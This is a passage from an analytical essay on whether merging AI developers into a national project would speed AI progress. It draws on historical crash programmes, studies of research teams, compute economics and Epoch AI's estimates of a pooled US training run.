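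Most of the later growth came from companies that had held no OSRD patents and from inventions that didn't cite any. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work gave new firms and inventors a reason to gather in the same places. But the benefits of OSRD occurred entirely in the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s.

The method can't fully separate new invention from invention that moved. Patenting fell after the war in the clusters with the least OSRD work, which suggests that some of it went elsewhere. But relocation within America probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because after the war US patenting in the most heavily funded technologies rose over 50% more than patenting at the British and French patent offices.

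None of this measures speed during the war. The wartime jump consists largely of patents that OSRD paid for, and it doesn't show when radar or mass-produced penicillin would have arrived without the agency. Gross and Sampat also did not compare contracts with a merger. They acknowledge that without a counterfactual it is hard to know whether funding elite institutions was the most efficient choice for OSRD.

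### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, the programme deliberately chose vaccines that used different technologies. Of the six main candidates, two delivered genetic instructions as messenger RNA, two used a modified virus to carry them and two contained a protein made outside the body. The government also funded a candidate from Merck and the non-profit IAVI, who abandoned it in January 2021.

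The Congressional Research Service lists three kinds of support: money for research, money for extra manufacturing capacity and advance purchases. Valverde (2020), in *How Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines are tied to Operation Warp Speed*, counted more than $9 billion in deals by November 2020. Moderna's agreements paid for research and development, while Pfizer's committed the government to buy the vaccine once regulators authorised it.

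Warp Speed as a whole began with about $10 billion and had about $18 billion by October 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* gives a figure of over $50 billion, but that money covered a broad set of medical supplies and countermeasures. Even $18 billion is well above what OSRD spent on research during the whole war, adjusted for inflation, though Warp Speed was also buying factories and hundreds of millions of doses.

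Vaccine developers normally test for safety in a small group, then in a larger one, then run a trial with tens of thousands of people to see whether the vaccine works. They pause between phases to study the results, and they build large factories once they are fairly confident the vaccine will work. Under Warp Speed, some phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies, and companies prepared to manufacture before the final results. GAO found that development otherwise followed traditional practices.

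The government also helped with shortages. One factory was waiting four to twelve weeks for materials that used to ship within a week, according to the trade publication FDAnews. By December 2020 officials had given priority to 18 supply contracts, much as wartime officials had done for the Manhattan Project, and the Army Corps of Engineers was supervising the expansion of factories. Regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December (Congressional Research Service, 2020), seven months after Warp Speed began.

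### Where the time was saved

The simplest saving came from not waiting. If a trial takes nine months and a factory takes six, doing one after the other takes fifteen months and doing them together takes nine. The price is that some factories will have nothing to make. Let p be the chance that the vaccine works, c the cost of the factory, m the number of months saved and V the value of having the vaccine one month sooner. Building early wastes c whenever the vaccine fails, so it adds (1 − p) · c to the expected cost. It gains m · V whenever the vaccine works. Building early is therefore worthwhile if

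m · V > c · (1 − p) / p

If a vaccine has an even chance of success, building its factory before the trials finish is justified when the months saved are worth more than the factory. If the chance is one in five, the months saved have to be worth more than four times as much as the factory. In a pandemic that was shutting down whole economies, they were easily worth that much.

A company facing the same choice would receive only a small part of V, so it might sensibly wait. Public money and guaranteed purchases changed that. Pfizer took no research money from Warp Speed, yet its vaccine was the first authorised, which suggests that a guaranteed buyer was enough for a rich company. This evidence is limited because Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, had development money from the German government. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, needed cash earlier.

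Neither money nor guarantees could replace the earlier science. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades and on vaccines against related coronaviruses for years. Moderna's first volunteers were injected in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began. OSRD had also relied on earlier science, and James Conant, Bush's deputy, wrote after the war that basic research should be done before a crisis.

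Nobody can say exactly how many months each factor saved, because the factors worked together. But without the earlier science, overlapping the trials would only have made them fail sooner.

### What this means for a pooled AGI project

Most of these methods don't need a merger. A government could give several AI developers priority for chips and electrical equipment, and it could fund several approaches to a hard research problem. Some of the methods would add little because AI companies already have paying customers and build data centres before they have trained the models that will use them. Separate companies also pursue parallel approaches without central planning, although those approaches may be much the same. Gross and Sampat think the American response to Covid had a similar gap, because it did well on vaccines but needed a central agency to cover treatments, testing and hospital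 practice. Such an agency could direct the work without employing the people who did it.

Sharing results is harder. In the earlier example of four equal developers with λ = 0.4, a full merger makes research about 1.7 times as fast if they had shared nothing before. An exchange like the one for penicillin, in which half of each developer's results reached the others, would achieve a large part of that gain by making all four about 1.4 times as fast, but competitors would have to agree to it. In OSRD's malaria programme, companies insisted on submitting information about their compounds in confidence, and the argument over how much to disclose lasted throughout the war. AI companies have more to lose by sharing, since their research results are a large part of what they sell.

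Contracts also can't combine every developer's chips in one training run. The radar laboratory is a better precedent for that than penicillin, because a very large model, like a radar set, is hard to build in separate pieces. The case for a merger is strongest if progress depends on the size of the largest run. If it depends on trying many ideas in smaller experiments, priority and shared results could provide much of the speed without a merger.

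### Crash programmes that failed

These conclusions rest on programmes that people remember because they worked. Historians and economists study failed crash programmes much less, so the famous cases make the method look more reliable than it is. Governments may also start such programmes when scientists already think success is close, in which case some of the speed would have come anyway. The record of OSRD is also biased because it depends partly on accounts by the people who ran the agency, which Gross and Sampat advise reading cautiously.

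While drug companies were growing penicillin from mould, OSRD organised a failed effort to make the drug chemically, with nine companies, two universities and the Agriculture Department. Some scientists promised results in months, but the chemistry was much harder than they expected. British and American teams also shared too little with each other, and the teams struggled to get enough penicillin for their tests. OSRD closed the programme once the mould-based method had succeeded. The programme may have slowed mould-based production, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make obsolete. The research did produce knowledge that led to useful semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

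The war on cancer also drew inspiration from the Manhattan Project. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, but the funding paid for a great deal of basic biology research that many later treatments depend on.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982, is the closest of these cases to a pooled AI project. The trade ministry brought researchers from competing electronics companies into one institute in Tokyo to build computers that could reason. They bet on a single approach, using specially designed machines with many processors to work through chains of logical rules. After about a decade they had working prototypes and a generation of trained researchers, but almost no commercial customers, partly because ordinary computers had become so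 much faster and cheaper. Pooling alone does not explain this result, since separate American companies made a similar bet on specialised AI computers in the 1980s and most of them failed too.

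## Merging research teams: Google DeepMind, Meta and studies of team size

The researchers in Japan's institute came from companies that went on competing with one another. Google and Meta have since each merged its own AI research groups, hoping to catch up with competitors. The leading independent laboratories have not merged with one another, so these two cases are the closest available examples of such a merger. Larger studies of whether researchers achieve more together mostly cover university scientists and inventors.

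### Google Brain and DeepMind

Until April 2023 Google had two leading AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which it had bought in 2014. On 20 April Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, combined them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. He said that one team with the company's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as a move to keep Google from falling behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier.

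Google gave no headcount for the new group. Its two halves had a difficult history, since DeepMind had tried for years to win more independence from Google and failed, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. But they had started to cooperate before the merger. In March 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that they were building a model called Gemini together to compete with OpenAI.

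At the time of the merger, Google's competitor to ChatGPT was Bard, which many reviewers thought was weaker. Gemini came out in December 2023, and by spring 2025 a newer version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, led a popular public ranking of chatbots. Some researchers disliked the new emphasis on products, according to Bloomberg, and several left. Three of the people Meta hired in 2025 had worked on Gemini, including Jack Rae, who led the first and largest stage of its training.

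Google's recovery fits Pichai's prediction, but there are several other explanations. Joint work on Gemini had begun before the merger. The merger added no compute, because both groups could already use Google's chips, but Google's spending on data centres rose steeply over the same years. Separately from the merger, Google also brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an August 2024 deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

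### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta reorganised its AI work after its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did worse than expected. Critics accused the company of publishing misleading test scores, and it kept delaying the largest version. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that all the company's work on large models would move into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division included the Llama teams, the product teams, the long-standing research group FAIR and a new laboratory for the next generation of models.

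Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, led the division with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI as part of the deal to hire Wang. Zuckerberg also named 11 new researchers, at least seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. He wanted a small group of very talented people to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", while the existing teams carried on with Llama.

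By August Meta was reorganising the division again, and Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers (Fortune, 2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the new laboratory. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Some of the new hires had left within two months, at least two of them for OpenAI. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, announced his departure in November. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026.

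We cannot tell from either case how merging affected the speed of research. Companies tend to reorganise when they have fallen behind, and some would have recovered anyway. Meta changed its leaders, staff, pay and data-centre budget at about the same time as its structure, so we cannot separate the effects of these changes. Its hires also moved talent between companies without adding to the industry's total, so any gain for Meta may have been a loss for OpenAI. A national project that recruited from every domestic laboratory would have the same problem unless people did better work together.

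### Working near other good researchers

To test whether people do better work together, the economist Enrico Moretti followed top American inventors in patent records from 1971 to 2007 and measured how each inventor's output changed with the number of other inventors in the same field and city. The elasticity was 0.066, which means that moving to a cluster four times as large raised an inventor's patents by about 10%.

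Inventors who move might have been about to do well anyway, so Moretti looked at inventors who stayed while their cluster shrank. Kodak's decline after 1996 cut the number of high-tech inventors in Rochester, New York, by about half. The productivity of inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or on photography fell by about 21% relative to that of inventors elsewhere.

A merger of AI laboratories would probably gain less than these figures suggest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are already in or near San Francisco. The figures are also compatible with a parallelisation exponent λ well below 1, because four times as many inventors can file four times as many patents across many fields without making any one technology improve four times as fast.

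Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found a similar effect among life scientists in 2010. They studied 112 eminent scientists whose early, unexpected deaths ended collaborations at times nobody had chosen. The scientists' co-authors published 5% to 8% less afterwards, adjusted for quality, and did not recover. The loss depended mostly on how close their research topics were and much less on whether they worked in the same place. A merger might therefore spread the benefit of a star researcher, but so might an agreement to share results between separate laboratories.

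The economist Benjamin Jones has explained why research teams grow even without mergers. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before reaching the frontier, so they specialise more narrowly and need more colleagues to cover the rest. In US patent data, he found that each decade the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% and the age at first invention rose by more than half a year. A pooled project would benefit most from specialisation if one laboratory had skills that the others lacked. Each leading AI developer already employs specialists in every stage of building a model, so the gain is probably small.

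Larger teams also have more coordinating to do. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Existing staff have to spend time training the newcomers, and the number of pairs of people who might need to talk, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a team of n, grows faster than the team. Four laboratories of 1,000 people each have a total of about two million pairs, while one laboratory of 4,000 has about eight million.

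Brooks drew on experience, not statistics, and admitted that he was oversimplifying. Managers avoid most of those conversations by dividing the work. In a 1989 computer simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid, extra staff always made a late project more expensive but did not always delay it further. Brooks's warning applies best to the first months of a merger, when people are learning one another's code and arguing about whose to keep. A takeoff that lasted less than a year could be over before the merged staff had settled down.

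### Large teams and original ideas

All of this concerns how much people produce. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked at how original the work is, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by its later citations:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means the paper replaced what came before, and a score near −1 means it developed existing work. As teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles on this measure, software by 50 and patents by 30. The pattern also held when the same people worked in teams of different sizes, so it does not arise only because original people prefer small teams.

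*SciSciNet*, a database that Wang later helped to build, shows the same decline across 48.6 million papers, while average citations rise with team size. According to *In search of innovative potential*, Wu and his colleagues adapted their score from an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed for patents, and many researchers have used it since. But citations are an imperfect guide to originality. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later papers that cite it will also cite one of its references, which lowers its score. The comparison is therefore unfair if larger teams write longer reference lists.

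A team's organisation may matter as well as its size. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* finds that teams with a steep hierarchy produce less novel work that goes out of date sooner, although their leaders publish more. It does not establish whether hierarchy is the cause. Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found firmer evidence in 2019 by studying fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Outsiders who had never worked with the star published about 8% more in the star's field, drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's approach while the star was alive.

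A merged AI project would give one research leadership control over nearly all the chips, which is more power than any star biologist had. If AGI needs only larger and better-engineered versions of today's systems, this may do little harm, because large teams are good at developing existing ideas. If it needs a new kind of system, the studies suggest that several independent groups would be better.

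### Whether chips or people are in short supply

These studies all consider only people as an input to research, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Pooling staff without chips would speed up research only if extra people could make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how fast research can go.

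Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that keeps its costs down should then use more compute per person, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

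ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is staff, w is pay and r is the price of compute. The estimate for σ was 2.58, based on 27 observations that each covered one company in one year, so compute and people looked like good substitutes.

A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the largest model. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, replacing research compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than pay. The estimate for σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

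The data are too rough to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A wrong but constant ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

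Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate from them to some extent and may get better at it.

The effect of a merger depends on what the project pools and how it uses the chips. The table applies both of Whitfill and Wu's versions to four equal developers, with λ = 0.4. The calculations use zero in place of −0.10 and, in the first row, equal weights for people and compute. They also assume that no developer had people or experiments to spare.

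| What the four developers pool | Pace of software progress if people can replace compute (σ = 2.58) | Pace if research needs near-frontier experiments (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.4 times | no change |
| Researchers and chips, with the largest training run kept the same size | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Researchers and chips, with the largest run four times as big | 1.7 times | no change |

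In the bottom right-hand case, the project has four times the chips, but each experiment is four times as big, so it can run no more experiments than before. It would have to choose between a larger model now and faster research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a pool that spent its extra chips on experiments would take about 20 months to gain as much as it would from a training run four times as big. It would take longer if ideas became harder to find, so a project in a hurry would probably choose the larger run.

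Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence cheaply by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

### When most of the researchers are AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are doing a growing share of the work in these companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. At OpenAI, agents ran for 5.7 working days for every day worked by the human research staff in November, up from 3.1 in mid-August and less than one before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did.

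Agents remove some of the extra work that Brooks described. A developer can copy an agent in moments, and the copy has the same skills, so nobody has to recruit it or spend months training it. OpenAI also reports that agents are good at fixing problems with its research software. Attendance fell at sessions that several of its teams held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

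People still need to check the agents' work. Over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its agents' sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic and relates it to Amdahl's law, from computing. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, however many agents do the rest. At this stage a merger would still gain something from its human staff, because more people could check the agents' work.

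The best outside evidence on how much agents speed up research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause.

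Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If 12 times the labour had doubled the pace of progress, the exponent linking labour to progress would be below 0.3. METR considered the poll very weak evidence, and the exponent would be higher if staff exaggerated. Still, the gap between 12 and two is a reason not to assume that a project with many more researchers, human or artificial, would advance in proportion.

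METR found no clear obstacle to further progress over the next year, in compute or anything else, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The public can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts partly on the grounds that the details might help other developers go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. If such details do help, a merger that made laboratories share their methods for using agents could bring a real gain in speed, even without adding staff.

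Once agents can do everything human researchers do, talent will be less scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could then use its compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such a company employs now. A merger would then mainly add chips for running agents and testing their ideas.

Those two uses compete, because the more agents a company runs, the fewer chips it has left for the experiments they propose. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. OpenAI also has evidence that its research compute rarely sits idle. In August, new security rules restricted work on its most capable model, and the compute used for experiments on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers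 moved their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A pooled project with central control of its chips could presumably shift them between uses just as quickly. But Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before agents did much research, so they can't show how many chips a project should use for experiments when it can have as many researchers as it likes.

Copied AI researchers may also duplicate more work than human ones. Thousands of agents built on the same model probably have similar habits, so they are likely to propose similar experiments and miss the same mistakes. Merging developers could reduce this problem at first, because each would bring a different model. But to get the most from its chips, the merged project might then run only the best one.

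## Epoch AI's estimate of a pooled US training run

If AI agents come to do most of the research, merging developers will mainly add chips. It then matters how many chips one project could gather and how large a model it could train on them. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest known run at the time, and 10,000 times that used for GPT-4.

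Berg and Ho considered an "AI Manhattan Project" that the US government starts, that consolidates the private sector's AI resources, including compute, and that invests about the same share of GDP in compute as the Manhattan Project or Apollo program spent at its peak. They assumed there would be enough money and political support, and asked whether there would be enough chips and electricity. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

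### From a budget to a training run

The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's peak of 0.8%, during Apollo, would be about $244 billion. Three years of the larger budget would pay for this run:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money that goes on hardware. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, bought 22 billion operations per second, and Berg and Ho expected this to improve by 30% a year, which gives the three terms in brackets. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so the run gets only 40% of their rated speed. The final 2 adjusts for number format, because the 22 billion figure is for 16-bit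 arithmetic and chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

The terms are multiplied together, so an error in one changes the estimate proportionally. Using the Manhattan budget would halve the run to about 6 × 10²⁸. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the bracketed term would shrink from 4 to 3 and the run to 9 × 10²⁸. Neither error would matter much for timing. The largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so halving a run sets it back by about six months.

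### Counting the chips instead

Berg and Ho also approached the question from the supply of chips. They estimated that the US already had about $99 billion of AI hardware by multiplying Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute and allowing for depreciation. On existing trends, American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the country would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, which count each AI chip as the number of H100s needed to match its peak speed.

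Berg and Ho say 100 days on those chips would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is more than their own assumptions support. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 27 million of them at 40% utilisation would do 1.85 × 10²⁹ in 100 days. This rounds to the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which probably came from this calculation. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take about 65% utilisation.

Industry was already on course to spend $230 billion, which is nearly the same as the Apollo-sized budget, so the government in this scenario adds very little money. It mostly takes control of chips that companies would have bought anyway.

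### How much electricity the run would need

Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They started from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10.2 kilowatts, added 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Then they multiplied by the 40% utilisation.

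The last step is doubtful because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power, and a site needs enough supply for when all its chips are busy. Without that step, the project needs about 18.5 GW, three times New York's average power use.

Real data centres are much closer to the higher figure. Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW works out at 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the computing hardware alone at Colossus 2, the Memphis site of xAI's successor SpaceXAI, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.86 kilowatts each. Even Meta's Hyperion, a site due in 2028 with newer chips, would need about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

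A requirement of 18.5 GW rather than 7.4 GW weakens the claim that power would not be a serious obstacle. Berg and Ho noted that American utilities planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. Their alternative was to expand a site already under construction and use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants. At 7.4 GW, this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity for a site in Abilene, or 6% of Pennsylvania's for one in Homer City. At 18.5 GW, the shares would be about 10% and 29%.

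These figures assume that the project puts every chip in one place, which Berg and Ho chose as the hardest case. Electricity is less of a problem at the national level. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projected that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, with or without a national project.

### Two years from everything, one year from merging

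Berg and Ho concluded that the whole package would bring compute scaling forward by about two years. That estimate depends on how fast the largest runs would have grown without it. The table shows how long after the end of 2027 ordinary growth from Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 and trained on about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would reach each size. It includes a fivefold column because Epoch AI now estimates growth since 2020 at about five times a year, with a range of four to six.

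| Run completed by the end of 2027 | Lead if runs grow 4 times a year | Lead if runs grow 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁸ ($122 billion a year) | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ ($244 billion a year) | 15 months | 8 months |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (the headline) | 19 months | 12 months |
| 3 × 10²⁹ (the text's figure for 27 million chips) | 23 months | 15 months |

Only the largest run on the slower trend comes close to two years.

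The estimate for merging alone is smaller and easier to defend. Even if the government found no extra electricity and the project devoted the same fraction of its chips to its largest run as companies do now, merging would give the largest US project four to five times as much compute. Berg and Ho count this as about a year of scaling. The head-start formula gives 12 to 14 months if runs grow fourfold a year and 10 to 12 months if they grow fivefold.

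If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The headline estimate for the pooled run is roughly nine times that. Merging accounts for a factor of four or five, which leaves a factor of about two, or half a year of growth. Since the budget barely exceeds what industry would have spent, most of that remaining factor probably comes from committing every chip to a single run. A separate company could do the same with its own chips if it were willing to stop serving customers for 100 days.

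### Delays that more chips may not remove

Berg and Ho had doubts of their own, and the most important for takeoff is that some steps have to happen in sequence. Before a very large run, developers do smaller "derisking" runs to find out whether their methods still work as models grow. Berg and Ho suggested that the need for these runs was part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than its developers had expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithms right before it commits its compute to a long run.

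A pooled project could shorten some of this. On 27 million chips, a trial run a tenth of the full size would take ten days. But engineers would still have to work out what had gone wrong, and some faults appear only at full scale. The chips would also arrive over three years, so the early trials would run on far fewer. A government in a hurry could skip some trials, as Groves skipped pilot plants, but it would risk using most of the country's AI chips for 100 days to train a model that didn't work.

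Training for longer is another way to get a bigger model, but it delays the result. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Berg and Ho also warned that a national project might start because of a war over Taiwan, where Nvidia has its best chips made. The government would then want the project most when it could buy the fewest chips. The shortage would affect merging existing computing power less than new spending, since the chips already in American data centres would still be there.

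The estimate leaves out the effect of such large purchases on prices. The 2026 market gives some idea of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as a growing constraint, and two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production. If the project had to pay 30% more for its hardware throughout, the budget calculation would give about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Higher prices would not affect chips that the project took over from existing companies.

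### The forecast at the end of 2026

Private companies already spend the share of GDP that Berg and Ho expected a national project to need. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put investment in AI data centres, chips and networking at about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as in the Apollo-sized budget.

The number of chips has also grown faster than Berg and Ho assumed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate continues and the United States has three-quarters of the chips, as in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the country would reach 27 million H100-equivalents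 around the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected.

Those chips are far apart, however. In November 2026 the largest site by electrical power was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene had about 824. Colossus 2 was the largest by computing power. A 100-day run using all of it at 40% utilisation would total about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It projected 3.5 million H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

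To carry out the plan on schedule, the government would have to link about eight sites of the largest size expected by the end of 2027. Developers have trained models across several campuses, but only below frontier scale. A single new site big enough for the run would not be ready in time, because even gigawatt-scale data centres can take up to two years to build and this one would be many times bigger.

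The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 3's. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Companies now publish very little about their training, so larger runs have probably taken place. But developers have also been putting a lot of compute into experiments to make training more efficient, and reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than models trained on less data. Bringing the largest run forward by a year may therefore bring AI capabilities forward by less than a year.

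### How much of the compute each company has

Berg and Ho's factor of four to five can now be checked against separate estimates for each developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these for December 2025, counting research, training and the running of products:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
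| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Merging them would have gained 11 months on the fourfold trend and about nine on the fivefold one, slightly less than the year Berg and Ho estimated.

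The five probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, which numbered between 12 and 16 million. Many of the others were used to recommend posts and advertisements, or belonged to cloud companies that rented them to other customers. If the US government had taken every AI chip in the country, it would have had five to seven times as much computing power as OpenAI, giving it a head start of 14 to 17 months. China had about 15% of the computing power in the supercomputer dataset, which would be around 2 million H100-equivalents. Merging all of China's chips would therefore have produced a project not much bigger than OpenAI.

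If American developers had devoted all their chips to one run at the end of 2025, they could have trained a model with about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 80 times as much as Grok 4. If their compute has since grown three- or fourfold, a 100-day run at the end of 2026 could use 1.3 to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, most of the total that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. The main obstacle is that the chips are already in use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products, which had around a billion users, and it used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. A government that pooled the chips would have to decide how much of this work to stop.

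The gain from a merger also depends on how much of the industry's compute the leading developers already have. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew about threefold each year, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster than OpenAI. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of its older Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, so some chips have moved to a leading developer without a merger. If OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with equal halves of the industry's compute, a merger would only double each one's compute. Neither could then grow much faster than the supply of chips, and at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, doubling would be equal to about nine months of growth.

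## The Genesis Mission and private spending: appropriations against revenue

Customers and investors have so far paid for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep doubling their compute. To sustain that growth, a government that pooled the developers would have to keep selling their models or find the money itself, usually from a legislature that votes on funding each year. The Genesis Mission, the US government's main programme for using AI in science, gives an idea of how much public money is available now.

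### Two equations for compute spending

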